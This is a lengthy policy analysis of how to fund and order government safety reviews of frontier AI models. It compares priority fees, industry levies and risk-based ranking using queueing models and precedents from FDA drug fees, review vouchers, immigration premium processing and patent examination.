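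Defenders of the drug fees have estimated the value of faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that producers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers $7 billion to $20 billion, for a total of $14 billion to $31 billion. They equated this gain with 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved, compared with at most 56,000 years lost to drugs that were withdrawn for safety reasons. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because it assumes that the user-fee act caused every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped no one.

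In a related paper, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the upper bound on the safety cost at $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Valuing each of the 56,000 life-years at $100,000 to $300,000 gives about the same cost range. The balance depends heavily on how many deaths one attributes to a single withdrawn drug, the painkiller Vioxx, and a much higher count would turn the net gain into a net loss.

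Even if the estimate is right, it applies poorly to AI. A patient with an untreated illness gains a great deal when a drug arrives a year sooner, but someone waiting a month for a new model can use the old one or a competitor's. The harms also differ, since a dangerous drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while a model that helps someone attack a hospital's network hurts people who never used it.

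A company cannot pay the FDA to move a drug from the 10-month review track to the six-month priority track, although it can buy a voucher for faster review from another company. The agency gives priority to drugs it judges to offer a significant medical advance, and it charges the same application fee on both tracks. The experience with drug fees since 1992 is therefore evidence that an industry's money can pay for reviewers and that more reviewers shorten reviews, but not that one company's payment should put it ahead of another.

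### What a month is worth to a developer

Supporters of paid priority need a further argument for that, and they could find one in the cost of delay. A month's wait costs some developers far more than others, and a price is a simple way to find out which ones. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Suppose a new model would add 5% to that rate, an assumed figure. The value of having the model on sale 30 days sooner would then be:

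$65 billion × 5% × 30/365 ≈ $267 million

That is about 27 times CAISSI's yearly budget. If the model added only 1%, the 30 days would still be worth about $53 million.

The $267 million is revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller because running a model for more customers uses a lot of computing power. The $65 billion is an annualised rate rather than a year's actual sales. Some customers would buy a month later, so the developer would lose little on those sales. The loss could exceed $267 million if a competitor launched first and won long contracts, or if the developer planned to replace the model after a few months, making a month a large part of its commercial life. The calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else, including users who would benefit from an earlier release and people whom a hastily tested model might harm.

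The largest omission is that the executive order does not require the developer to wait. The 30 days are valuable only if the developer would otherwise delay the launch, whether to fix problems, reassure customers or avoid a conflict with the government.

Supporters could concede most of this and still argue for paid priority. If the time were worth a tenth of the estimate, about $27 million, a developer of Anthropic's size might still pay $20 million. Five such payments would cover the $100 million that Obernolte thinks CAISSI needs. However, few developers are that large, and a public reviewer bound by full-cost pricing could not charge them what the time was worth to them.

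The same calculation shows a problem with using price to identify the most urgent case. A developer with $650 million in revenue and the same 5% gain would value the month at only $2.7 million. The month matters just as much to that developer relative to its size, but the larger one would outbid it in any auction.

### The case against selling priority

An opponent could accept all these figures and still reject the fee, because a developer's lost revenue is a poor guide to the danger its model poses. A modest update to a popular assistant might earn more in its first month than a new model that is much better at hacking. If evaluators have time to test only one before launch, they should test the new model, however much the update's developer is willing to pay.

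Opponents also expect rushed testing to be less thorough. Evaluators who have promised a report by day 15 may drop the slowest tests, such as following an agent through every step of a long task. Critics of the drug fees made a similar argument. *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate* (Lurie, 2002) cites a 1998 survey by Public Citizen, a consumer group, in which FDA physicians said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved over the previous three years.

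The remaining worry is that a company that pays for speed becomes a client. An agency whose salaries depend on priority fees has to keep its clients satisfied, and it would lose them if standard review became fast enough. Wolfe (2014), who founded the Public Citizen group where Lurie worked, concluded that drug fees seemed to affect approvals. He attributed this to the money and also to the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with the act and its renewals. Lurie and Wolfe both wrote about fees that every drug company pays. An opponent of paid priority would expect stronger pressure when a particular company pays for a particular review.

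The closest argument in AI concerns who employs the evaluators. In the Federation of American Scientists paper, Mingyan Liu favours federally funded research centres partly because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They therefore do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, and have no stake in whether a model counts as a covered frontier model. Liu was writing about assessments under the executive order and did not discuss a priority fee, but such a fee would give an assessor the kind of stake she wants to avoid.

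An opponent might add that a priority fee would pay for more reviewers at CAISI without giving their findings any more weight. Transformer reported that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

The weakness of this position is that refusing to sell priority does nothing about a shortage of reviewers. If Congress keeps the centre's budget at $10 million, the centre will have to test fewer models or test each one less, and some of the resulting harm will also fall on the public. Opponents of paid priority can reply that the missing $90 million is a small sum for the federal government, and that Carpenter and colleagues' findings give no reason to prefer industry money to tax money. That is an argument about what Congress should do, and it does not help the centre in a year when Congress does nothing.

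### Charging every developer

Under the third position, the industry pays, but no payment buys a company anything specific. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) present a detailed version for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They point out that many of today's private evaluators are small and could easily come to depend on the companies whose models they test. Philanthropic donations have filled part of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too small and unpredictable.

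They propose a common fund to which each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so an assessor would have no reason to please a developer in the hope of being hired again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding.

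An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society groups. It would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience in attacking systems to find their weaknesses, and would approve a set of testing methods. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a fixed period. Koivula and Tlaie argue that independent management would help with the antitrust scrutiny that competitors can attract when they pool money. They point to the existing AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit Meridian Institute ran at first.

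The sums are significant, since two companies paying $50 million each would match Obernolte's $100 million. But basing payments on capital spending could cause disputes. A developer that builds its own data centres has high capital spending, while one that rents computing power from a cloud provider records much of the same cost as an operating expense. The two could train equally dangerous models and owe very different amounts. Because the fund is voluntary, companies could also refuse to contribute. The plan covers who pays and who chooses the assessor, but not which model the assessor should test first.

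The European Union already has a compulsory charge of this kind for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission collects a yearly supervisory fee from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fees cover the Commission's cost of supervising these companies. Each company's share depends mainly on its number of users and is capped at 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous year. Koivula and Tlaie use the same percentage, but the EU's is a ceiling and applies to profit. Meta complained that a platform running at a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has. The same ceiling in AI would exempt any developer that spent more on computing than it earned.

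Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set their fees for 2023 on procedural grounds. The Commission had laid down its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies, when it should have used a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the error, and it did not remove the duty to pay. The ruling suggests that the formula for an AI levy should be set in a general rule before any bills are sent, because developers would have a strong incentive to dispute what counts as "capital spending on general-purpose AI".

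After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies above a minimum size must pay the board a yearly "accounting support fee", largely in proportion to their stock market value. Congress extended the fee to brokers and dealers in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget and the fee each year. Under the 2002 law, the receipts are not public money, so the board can spend them without an appropriation and does not hand them to the Treasury. Congress could use the same wording to give an AI reviewer a secure income.

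The audit fee pays only for supervision, and each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor. A similar fee under the FRONTIER Act could fund the office that licenses and checks the independent verification organisations, but developers could still pay those organisations for faster work unless a rule forbade it. The fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would also take over paying for the assessment itself.

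### Ranking models by risk

Once payment no longer determines the order of review, the reviewer needs another rule. It could take models in order of arrival, but supporters of a levy have good reason to prefer a ranking by risk. The FDA already sets priorities in the public interest when it favors drugs with the greatest expected medical benefit. An AI reviewer ranking by risk would instead give priority to the models that could do the most harm.

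A team could screen all the models briefly, then rank them for full review. In the earlier example, one team takes 30 days to review each of three models that arrive on the same day. Suppose A's model is a small update to one the team has already tested. B plans to publish its new model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a copy, and could not recall them afterwards. C has a large commercial launch and would have paid for priority. The team spends two days screening all three models, using short tests and the developers' own results, and decides to start with B's. It finishes B's model on day 32, C's on day 62 and A's on day 92. It might instead decide after the screening that A's update needs only a few days, and test it before C's.

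The cyber threshold in the executive order already works as a first screening of this kind. The order does not set which of several covered models is reviewed first, so ranking them by risk would add to it.

This method requires the reviewer to estimate a model's danger before running the tests that measure it. The estimate must rely partly on information from the developer, who could play down a dangerous capability to avoid attention or exaggerate one to be reviewed sooner. Developers of the most dangerous models also get the earliest answers, while those with harmless models wait longest. The wait does little damage while review is voluntary, since developers can release their models anyway. If review became compulsory, the screening would have to clear low-risk models quickly, or developers would be penalized for building them.

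The main objection to a levy is that the reviewer receives the money however slowly it works. A company that pays a levy cannot demand a refund when a report is late, as it could if it had paid for delivery by a set date. Supporters can point to the drug fees, most of which work much like a levy. About two-thirds of the revenue was meant to come from yearly charges on factories and products, which companies owed whether or not they had an application under review. Approval times still fell, because the fees came with published deadlines and an expiry date.

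The yearly charges also gave the FDA a steadier income than application fees alone could have. GAO reported that from fiscal 1998 to 2002 the agency still collected about $57 million less than it had estimated, mainly because companies submitted fewer applications than expected, and that it had to use fees collected earlier to keep its reviewers. An AI reviewer funded by priority fees from a handful of developers could lose a large part of its income if two of them postponed a launch.

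If developers pay a levy and reviews are ordered by risk, a developer with an urgent release still can't move up the queue. Suppose developer B is ranked ahead of developer C, but C would lose $200 million by waiting and B would lose almost nothing. Both might prefer to trade places, and a strict ranking would prevent it. Supporters of the ranking could reply that the reviewer put B first to protect the public, which would have no say in the trade. They could also allow swaps between models of similar risk, or use the levy to hire a second review team so that the order matters less.

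### The facts in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about fairness, and evidence about the effects of a fee would not resolve it. Much of the rest depends on four factual questions. Would a priority fee make developers who do not pay wait longer, or would it fund enough extra reviewers to shorten the wait for everyone? Do evaluators test less thoroughly when they have promised to finish sooner? Do they become more lenient towards developers that pay them for speed? Would more of the scrutiny and delay fall on smaller developers, which have less money to spend on avoiding it?

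## What paid priority does to other developers' waits

A priority fee makes other developers wait longer unless the reviewer can use the money to work faster. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives rough estimates of both the added wait and the time saved by faster work. Unlike the models in the earlier example of developers A, B and C, real models arrive at irregular times and some take much longer to test than others, so a queue can form even when the review team has enough time for all the work.

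### One team and two groups of developers

Suppose one team reviews one model at a time, and models arrive at random and independently of one another. Developers who pay go ahead of those who don't, but the team always finishes a review it has started. The average waits are then:

Paying developers: W₁ = W₀ ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

Other developers: W₂ = W₀ ÷ [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ)]

Here ρ (rho) is the share of time the team is busy. It equals the average number of models arriving per week multiplied by the average length of a review in weeks. ρ₁ is the share of time the team spends on paying developers' models. W₀ is the average time a newly arrived model waits for the team to finish the review in progress, counted as zero if the team is free. W₁ and W₂ cover only the wait before a review starts and don't include the testing itself.

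Kleinrock (1967), in *Optimum Bribing for Queue Position*, proved a more general version in which customers pay different amounts and stand ahead of everyone who paid less. The formulas above are the case with only two amounts, zero and the fee. A paying developer waits for the review in progress and then for the paying developers already in line, whose reviews take ρ₁W₁ on average. So W₁ = W₀ + ρ₁W₁, which gives the first formula. A developer who doesn't pay waits for everyone already in line and for every paying developer who arrives in the meantime. Adding these up gives the second formula, W₂ = W₁ ÷ (1 − ρ).

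Now suppose a model arrives every four weeks on average and a review takes three weeks on average, so the team is busy 75% of the time. Review lengths follow an exponential distribution, with most reviews fairly short and a few very long. A review in progress has three more weeks to run on average, however long it has already taken, so W₀ is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 weeks. If the team takes models in order of arrival, every developer waits 2.25 ÷ 0.25 = 9 weeks on average. The table gives the waits when some developers pay for priority.

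| Share of developers who pay | Payers' average wait | Others' average wait | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 10% | 2.4 weeks | 9.7 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 50% | 3.6 weeks | 14.4 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 90% | 6.9 weeks | 27.7 weeks | 9 weeks |
| All | 9 weeks | – | 9 weeks |

The overall average wait stays at nine weeks because the team does the same work in a different order. It would rise if paid reviews took longer, on average, than unpaid ones.

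The first few buyers save more than six weeks each and add less than a week to everyone else's wait. Once most developers pay, the payers save only about two weeks, and the few who refuse wait more than six months. A developer might then pay just to avoid being overtaken. If everyone pays, they all wait nine weeks, the same as if nobody had paid, and they have lost the fee. A seller might aim to have everyone pay. *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (2020) describes a way to maximise income from customers who all mind waiting equally, in which the seller draws a random price for each customer and every customer buys.

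Developers who don't pay wait 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) times as long as those who do, where ρ is the share of time the review team is busy. They wait four times as long when the team is busy 75% of the time, and ten times as long at 90%. If models arrived faster than the team could review them, the unpaid queue would grow without limit, but under Kleinrock's formula customers who pay enough would still have a finite wait.

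### When the fee makes the team faster

Suppose instead that the fees raise the team's capacity by a quarter, so that a review takes 2.4 weeks on average. The team is now busy 60% of the time and W₀ falls to 1.44 weeks. If half the developers pay, they wait about 2.1 weeks and the others about 5.1, all less than the original nine weeks. But if a levy or Congress funded the same capacity and nobody had priority, every developer would wait 3.6 weeks, which is better for those who don't pay.

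A smaller improvement is enough to keep the fee from harming developers who don't pay. If half the developers pay, the average review time has to fall from three weeks to about 2.74 for the rest to wait no longer than the nine weeks they waited before the fee. That is a 10% increase in capacity.

A second team of the same speed would shorten waits far more than the 10% case does. Even without priority, the average wait would fall to about half a week, because both teams would rarely be busy at once. If a law defines success as nobody else waiting longer, a fee could meet that condition without achieving most of the possible improvement.

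### Where AI reviews depart from the formulas

The four-week and three-week averages are assumptions, because nobody has published the figures needed to apply these formulas to CAISSI. The waits are also long-run averages. One model every four weeks is only 13 a year, so the real waits in any one year could be far from the average.

The formulas also assume that one developer's release has no effect on another's. Competitors may well hurry to answer each other's launches, in which case several models would arrive within days of each other. Such clustering lengthens the typical wait and makes priority more valuable when the team has the least time to spare. But only a handful of developers submit models, and a developer still waiting for one review is less likely to submit another. This keeps the queue shorter than it could get under the formulas.

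If every review had a fixed length of three weeks, W₀ and every wait in the table would be half as large. Executive Order 14409, however, limits the review window to 30 days. If too many models arrive at once, the reviewer can't put some of them off until the next quarter and has to divide its staff among them.

Suppose six evaluators have three models to test in the same 30 days. An equal split gives each model 60 person-days of work. If one developer pays and gets four of the evaluators, its model receives 120 person-days and the other two receive 30 each. All three reports still arrive on day 30, so records of waiting times would not show that the developers who did not pay lost half their testing.

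The length of a review is partly a choice, even without a fixed window. *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan, 2026) analyses a server that decides whom to serve first and how much work to do for each customer. Its main application is AI services that can vary how long they reason about a task. Doing more work for one customer improves that customer's result but makes those behind wait longer.

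Elmachtoub and colleagues compared a planner who knows how much each customer minds waiting with a seller who only offers a menu of prices. When impatience varies gradually across customers, the best plan serves the impatient ones first and does less work for them, and a price menu can reproduce it. With only two types of customer, the best plan may serve the patient ones first, if there are enough of them, and do less work for each. A price menu can't achieve this, because the impatient customers would choose the faster option. They proved that the best menu delivers at least 75% of the planner's total benefit when the value of the service is proportional to the work. In simulations based on coding agents, where that condition need not hold, the menu lost up to 53.4% of the benefit.

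Short jobs explain part of this. Suppose a developer pays to have a 30-day review of a large model done ahead of three two-day reviews of minor updates. That developer saves six days, and each of the other three waits 30 days longer. A sensible planner would do the updates first, even if the large model's developer was in the greatest hurry. The 75% figure doesn't apply to safety testing, because the calculation counts only the benefit to customers, and much of the benefit of testing a model thoroughly goes to the public.

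### What money can buy quickly

Whether a fee can produce the 10% depends on what limits the team. Computing power is the easiest to add. For unclassified tests, an evaluator can rent it from a cloud company, or the developer can allow more use of its own servers. Automated tests then finish sooner because more copies of the model run at once. Classified tests need machines in an approved facility, so a rental contract alone will not help.

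Specialists are harder to find. An agency can bring in contractors or borrow staff from a national laboratory. But if CAISI hires a specialist away from a private evaluator, the developers who rely on that evaluator will wait longer. Experienced evaluators must also spend time training new staff, so capacity may fall before it rises.

Security clearances add months because the government must investigate a person's background before granting access to secret material. Secure rooms must be built and officially approved. A one-off payment comes too late for either, so the agency would need several years of reliable income.

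The scarcest of these inputs limits how fast reviews can go. Extra computing power doesn't help if finished test results are waiting for the only cleared biologist. But if automated tests are the slow part, a fairly small purchase of computing power can keep other developers from waiting longer. Suppose the fees pay for enough to cut paid reviews from 3 weeks to 2.5, with the same tests, and unpaid reviews still take 3. If half the developers pay, they wait about 2.8 weeks and the rest wait about 8.9, slightly less than the original 9. The paying developers still go ahead of the others, but their reviews occupy the team for less time.

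A reviewer could therefore sell priority only when the fee can immediately buy more of whatever is in short supply. It could refuse to sell priority for biological tests when it is short of biologists, but sell it for automated cyber tests when it is short only of computing power. The reviewer would have to know which shortage was delaying each kind of test and disclose it publicly.

### Why a seller might keep the standard queue slow

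The second team in the example would eliminate most of the demand for priority, because few developers would pay much to avoid a wait of half a week. A reviewer that depends on priority fees therefore has a financial reason not to shorten waits too much.

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal raised a similar concern about corruption, citing an Indian government report suggesting that officials delay their work to attract more bribes. Lui (1985), in *An Equilibrium Queuing Model of Bribery*, tested the idea mathematically, using Kleinrock's rule that whoever pays more goes first. Customers in Lui's model decide how much to pay and may leave, since they can buy the same thing elsewhere at a known price. The official chooses how fast to work.

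Lui found that slower work raises the official's income only as long as every customer still joins the queue. Beyond that point, the official loses payments from customers who leave. In Lui's illustrative example, income is highest when the arriving work would keep the official busy half the time. An official who was busy 75% of the time before payments became possible would speed up, while one who was busy 25% of the time would slow down. If the official can also charge everyone a fee to join, and sets that fee to maximise income, working faster always raises income. Lui concluded that officials were unlikely to slow down the queue.

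Later models are less reassuring. In *Decentralized regulation of a queue* (1995), customers also bid for priority, and the most profitable service speed is never faster than the one that is best for society and may be slower. *Incentive-Compatible Revenue Management in Queueing Systems* (Afèche, 2013) studies a firm that can't tell its patient customers from its impatient ones. The firm may earn most by serving the impatient customers first and making the patient ones wait longer than its capacity requires.

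Lui's official works at one speed for everybody, so slowing down also drives away customers who pay. Afèche's firm instead slows only the cheaper service. *Queueing with Strategic Delay* describes a simple way to do this, which is to finish the work and hold back the result. An impatient customer will then pay more for immediate release. An AI evaluator could do the same by completing a standard report on day 20 and sending it on day 30.

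Deliberate delay isn't profitable in every market. Afèche gives conditions for when it is, based on prices, waiting times and the relative size of the two groups, and it can be profitable whether capacity is plentiful or scarce. Xiao (2024), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, considered a case closer to CAISSI, where the ordinary service is free. In that case, the seller's income from priority rises as the wait for the free service gets longer.

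*The Pitfalls of a Partially Honest Bureaucracy* models officials who award permits over time to applicants who can reapply if they fail. In the model, dishonest officials cause delays to collect more in bribes, and they also give permits to the wrong applicants. Having more honest officials doesn't always improve the outcome. Although a lawful, published fee is not a bribe, the finding on delay weakens any general claim that officials work faster when applicants pay for position.

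Federal fee rules reduce an agency's incentive to delay reviews, because an agency that may charge only its full cost, and must send the money to the Treasury, gains nothing by making people wait. Lui noted that a server who doesn't keep the payments may also have no incentive to speed up. Letting the agency keep its fees would allow it to hire, but would also give its managers an income to protect. A private evaluator keeps what it earns, so Afèche's analysis applies to it more directly, though an evaluator that delays its standard reports may lose clients to a faster competitor.

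Developers can also skip a voluntary review if the standard queue is too slow, much as Lui's customers can buy elsewhere. If the law made review compulsory, a reviewer that sells priority could slow the standard queue without losing anyone. The risk of deliberate delay would therefore be greatest under a compulsory scheme with a single reviewer. Such a scheme would need a deadline for standard reviews. It could also require the reviewer to record both the day testing ended and the day the report went out, since outsiders can't otherwise tell a report being held back from one still in progress.

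### Priority review vouchers for drugs

Drug vouchers are the clearest case of companies paying for an earlier place in a government reviewer's schedule. When a company redeems one, the FDA aims to review its drug in six months instead of ten. GAO's *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020) counted 31 vouchers awarded from fiscal 2009 to 2019 for drugs against tropical diseases, rare childhood diseases and threats such as anthrax. Companies had redeemed 16 of them, including 12 acquired from other companies.

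Known resale prices ranged from $67.5 million to $350 million, and from February 2017 they settled between $80 million and $130 million. At the later prices, a buyer paid $20 million to $32.5 million for each month saved. Some of a voucher's value comes from overtaking a competitor. Three companies told GAO that they might redeem a voucher to get a drug to market before a rival's, but if both rivals had vouchers, neither would gain a lead.

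The FDA charges the company that redeems the voucher a separate fee, which ranged from $2.33 million to $5.28 million between fiscal 2011 and GAO's report. The 16 redemptions brought in almost $44 million, or about $2.75 million each. The fee is supposed to cover the extra cost of a faster review, but the agency doesn't track what the vouchers cost it, so it can't tell whether the fee is enough.

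FDA officials told GAO that the childhood-disease vouchers substantially strained the agency's workload because reviewers had to do a great deal of work in less time. A company using a voucher gives 90 days' notice, which officials said might not be enough to find the right staff. The voucher programmes as a whole involved more than 11 offices and sometimes diverted resources from the agency's public health priorities. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported further complaints from an earlier GAO study that the FDA could not move reviewers between divisions at short notice, and could not hire ahead because it didn't know which division would get the next voucher.

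Some of the people GAO interviewed were less sympathetic. One researcher pointed out that the FDA never knows how many applications of any type it will receive in a year. Others noted that the agency collects the extra fee to pay for these reviews. Both points are fair, but a fee paid with the application does not by itself give a division the heart specialist it needs.

The complaints are evidence of displaced work, though GAO did not measure whether other companies' drugs took longer. Any effect would be hard to find, since redemptions made up less than 1% of the FDA's reviews each year from 2011 to 2018. For fiscal 2025, the FDA reported that it had so far met its time goals for all new drugs on both the standard and priority tracks, but a standard review could slip from eight months to nine and still meet its ten-month goal.

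An AI reviewer would have much less room for paid work. With 13 reviews a year, as in the example, one paid review is nearly 8% of the total. The cost of each review would also be unstable. According to Citeline's *US FDA's New Voucher Fee Reveals Standard, Priority Review Cost Spike*, the fee for redeeming a voucher rose 89% in fiscal 2025, after the cost of assessments rose and their number fell. With so few reviews, an AI reviewer's fee could swing more if it were based on the previous year's average cost.

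The FDA has since added a "national priority" voucher, which it awards to drugs it selects. In Bloomberg Government's *FDA’s New Fast Drug Review Plan Comes With Trade-Offs for Pharma*, Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said the programme brought no extra staff, and predicted that some companies would overtake their competitors while others were "left behind". The offices doing the reviews had recently lost staff. Jungman's prediction is only a forecast, but it matches the formulas for a team that grants priority without adding capacity.

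These vouchers also show a risk of granting priority without charging for it. CSPI (2026) objected that the selection criteria were vague and opaque, and that the FDA issued its written considerations in January 2026, after it had already chosen 18 of the 22 drugs. If officials chose which AI models to review first, other developers would wait just as long as they would behind a model whose developer had paid, and would find it harder to learn why.

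### Premium processing of immigration petitions

An employer that wants to hire a foreign worker can pay US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for "premium processing", which requires the agency to act on the petition within a set time, now 15 business days for most work visas. The service opened in 2001 at $1,000, and the fee for the main work-visa petitions has been $2,965 since March 2026. If USCIS misses the deadline, it refunds the fee. It can meet the deadline by asking the employer for more evidence, and a new period begins when the employer responds.

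The agency keeps this money instead of paying it to the Treasury. The original law, from 2000, let it spend the money on the premium service and on improving its processing in general, so other applicants could in principle benefit.

In practice, applicants who didn't pay for premium processing sometimes waited behind those who did. In March 2017 USCIS announced that it would suspend premium processing for H-1B petitions, which cover skilled workers, for up to six months. It said that a high volume of new petitions and a surge in premium requests had kept it from processing older petitions. It suspended the service for many H-1B petitions again in 2018. The agency had collected premium fees for years by then, but it still had to suspend the service to reduce its backlog.

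In October 2020, Congress required USCIS to set up processes to ensure that premium processing, or its expansion, did not lengthen the wait for anyone outside the service. The same law, the Emergency Stopgap USCIS Stabilization Act, raised the fee, allowed premium processing for more types of application and let the agency use the income to reduce its backlogs. USCIS cited the requirement about waits when it extended the service in stages in 2022. For the first new groups of petitions, it started with those that had been waiting longest.

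It is uncertain whether the condition held. Ordinary waits for many applications grew around the time of the pandemic, but the agency had also closed offices and frozen hiring, and the number of applications changed from year to year. Premium processing may therefore not have caused the longer waits. Even if waits later fell, they might have fallen further without premium cases. To isolate the effect of premium processing, a study would have to compare similar offices or types of application with and without it.

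USCIS handles very large numbers of fairly similar petitions, so it can train staff in advance and move work between offices. CAISSI can do much less of either. A condition like the one from 2020 would still be useful in a law on AI review if Congress also required the centre to publish how long developers wait and how much testing each model gets. The centre would need to start recording both before it sold its first priority review, so that later figures had a baseline.

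## Whether faster review is less thorough

A priority fee that buys an earlier start need not make testing less thorough, and it may leave time for more of it. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 1 June and the review team would normally be free on 20 May, 12 days before the launch. If the developer pays for a start on 2 May and keeps the same launch date, the team has 30 days, which gives testers 18 more days to find faults before the launch.

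An early start helps less if the model isn't finished. A developer that keeps training its model through May will release something different from what the team tested, and the team will have to repeat at least some tests on the final version.

Finishing a review earlier carries more risk, but there is no known published comparison of fast and slow reviews of the same AI model. The closest evidence comes from the FDA and the US Patent and Trademark Office, where some decisions have had much tighter deadlines than others.

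### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The FDA's deadlines for drug reviews run from the day a company submits its application. Once a review has missed its deadline, it can no longer count towards the agency's goal of finishing 90% of reviews on time, so reviewers have less reason to hurry. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore expected approvals to bunch up just before the deadline and fall off after it (*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, 2012).

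They tested this on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug it had not yet approved. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth. For standard drugs, the likelihood of approval peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month after the deadline became 10 months. Since the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly changed when the agency made its decisions.

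It is harder to establish whether this also made the decisions worse. Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, Carpenter and his co-authors compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time. The ranges in the table follow from their published coefficients and standard errors.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs | Approximate 95% range |
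|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form taken off the market | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The drugs approved just before a deadline also drew more safety alerts. The range for withdrawals is very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The result for dosage forms is compatible with no effect.

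Carpenter and his co-authors suspected that review suffered most in its last stage, when the FDA settles the wording of the label, which tells doctors who should not take the drug and what to watch for. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. The agency also consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had deadlines. It may have consulted them even less often for drugs approved just before a deadline, but that result was statistically significant in only one of two models. An AI evaluator has a similar last stage, in which the team decides what its results mean and what to tell the developer and the government. A late start to testing or a slow server would first reduce the time left for that stage.

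FDA officials have disputed these findings for years. Officials including Clark Nardinelli and Michael Lanthier objected to an earlier study of deadlines and drug safety, which Carpenter published in 2008 with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Nardinelli and Lanthier joined Schick in arguing that the 2012 paper also contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added those explanations, the link between time limits and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli and Lanthier's earlier defense of the agency doesn't make them wrong about the data. The evidence that approvals bunched is therefore stronger than the evidence that the bunching caused harm.

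In *The risk we bear*, Olson (2008) studied the length of the whole review instead of its last weeks. For drugs that the FDA approved from 1990 to 2001, she counted serious adverse reactions in the two years after approval. She controlled for how widely each drug was used, how novel it was, whether it was already on sale abroad, and patients' age, sex and medical conditions. The study covered 310 drugs and 96,751 serious reactions, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal health research agency that partly funded the work. A review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious reactions, 11% more hospitalisations and 11% more deaths. The average drug had about 312 serious reactions, so 12% would be roughly 37 more.

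After Olson accounted for review speed, user fees had little association with adverse reactions. If the same held for AI, a rushed review would be equally risky whether or not the developer paid for it. But average drug review times in her sample fell from 31 months to under 17, which is still many times the 30 days that the executive order allows. Her 12% figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of cutting a review from 30 days to 15.

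### Why the drug studies do not isolate haste

FDA reviewers choose when to decide, and they probably approve a straightforward drug early and use all the available time on a doubtful one. The doubtful drug might have caused trouble even after a much longer review, in which case the difficulty of the drug would explain both the late approval and the later harm. Carpenter and his co-authors adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience, and also compared drugs that were similar on such measures. They acknowledged that no study of this kind can rule out unmeasured causes.

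Olson's comparison has a similar weakness. The drugs that the FDA prioritizes may go to patients who are already sicker. She controlled for patients' recorded conditions, but patients with the same diagnosis can differ a great deal. The reaction counts are also uncertain, since doctors and manufacturers report suspected reactions and many reactions go unreported. Other researchers found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn did not change after the 1992 act. Faster review may have done no harm, or the extra reviewers paid for by the fees may have made up for the shorter time.

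The FDA has since promised much faster reviews. Under the national priority vouchers introduced in June 2025, it aims to decide within one to two months of a final application instead of the usual 10 to 12. A company must send the manufacturing section and a draft label at least 60 days before that application, so the agency has some of the documents for three to four months. AI evaluators could likewise ask for technical documents and set up their equipment before a short review begins. It is too early to tell from the vouchers whether such short reviews are safe. Olson counted reactions over two years, and by December 2026 no drug approved under the programme had been in use under that approval for that long.

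### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Promotions at the Patent Office come closer to an experiment, because promoted examiners get less time for each application. An examiner has 45.1 hours for an application on artificial intelligence at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 hours at GS-14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions. A peer-reviewed economics journal published a later version in 2017.

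As an examiner's hours fell by about half, the share of applications that the examiner granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The office granted 68% of applications overall. Examiners also did less of the slowest work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner has to find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. The share of rejections on this ground fell with each promotion, and so did the share of earlier documents that the examiner found, rather than the applicant. Owners were less likely to pay to renew patents granted by the examiners with the fewest hours, which suggests the additional patents were worth less.

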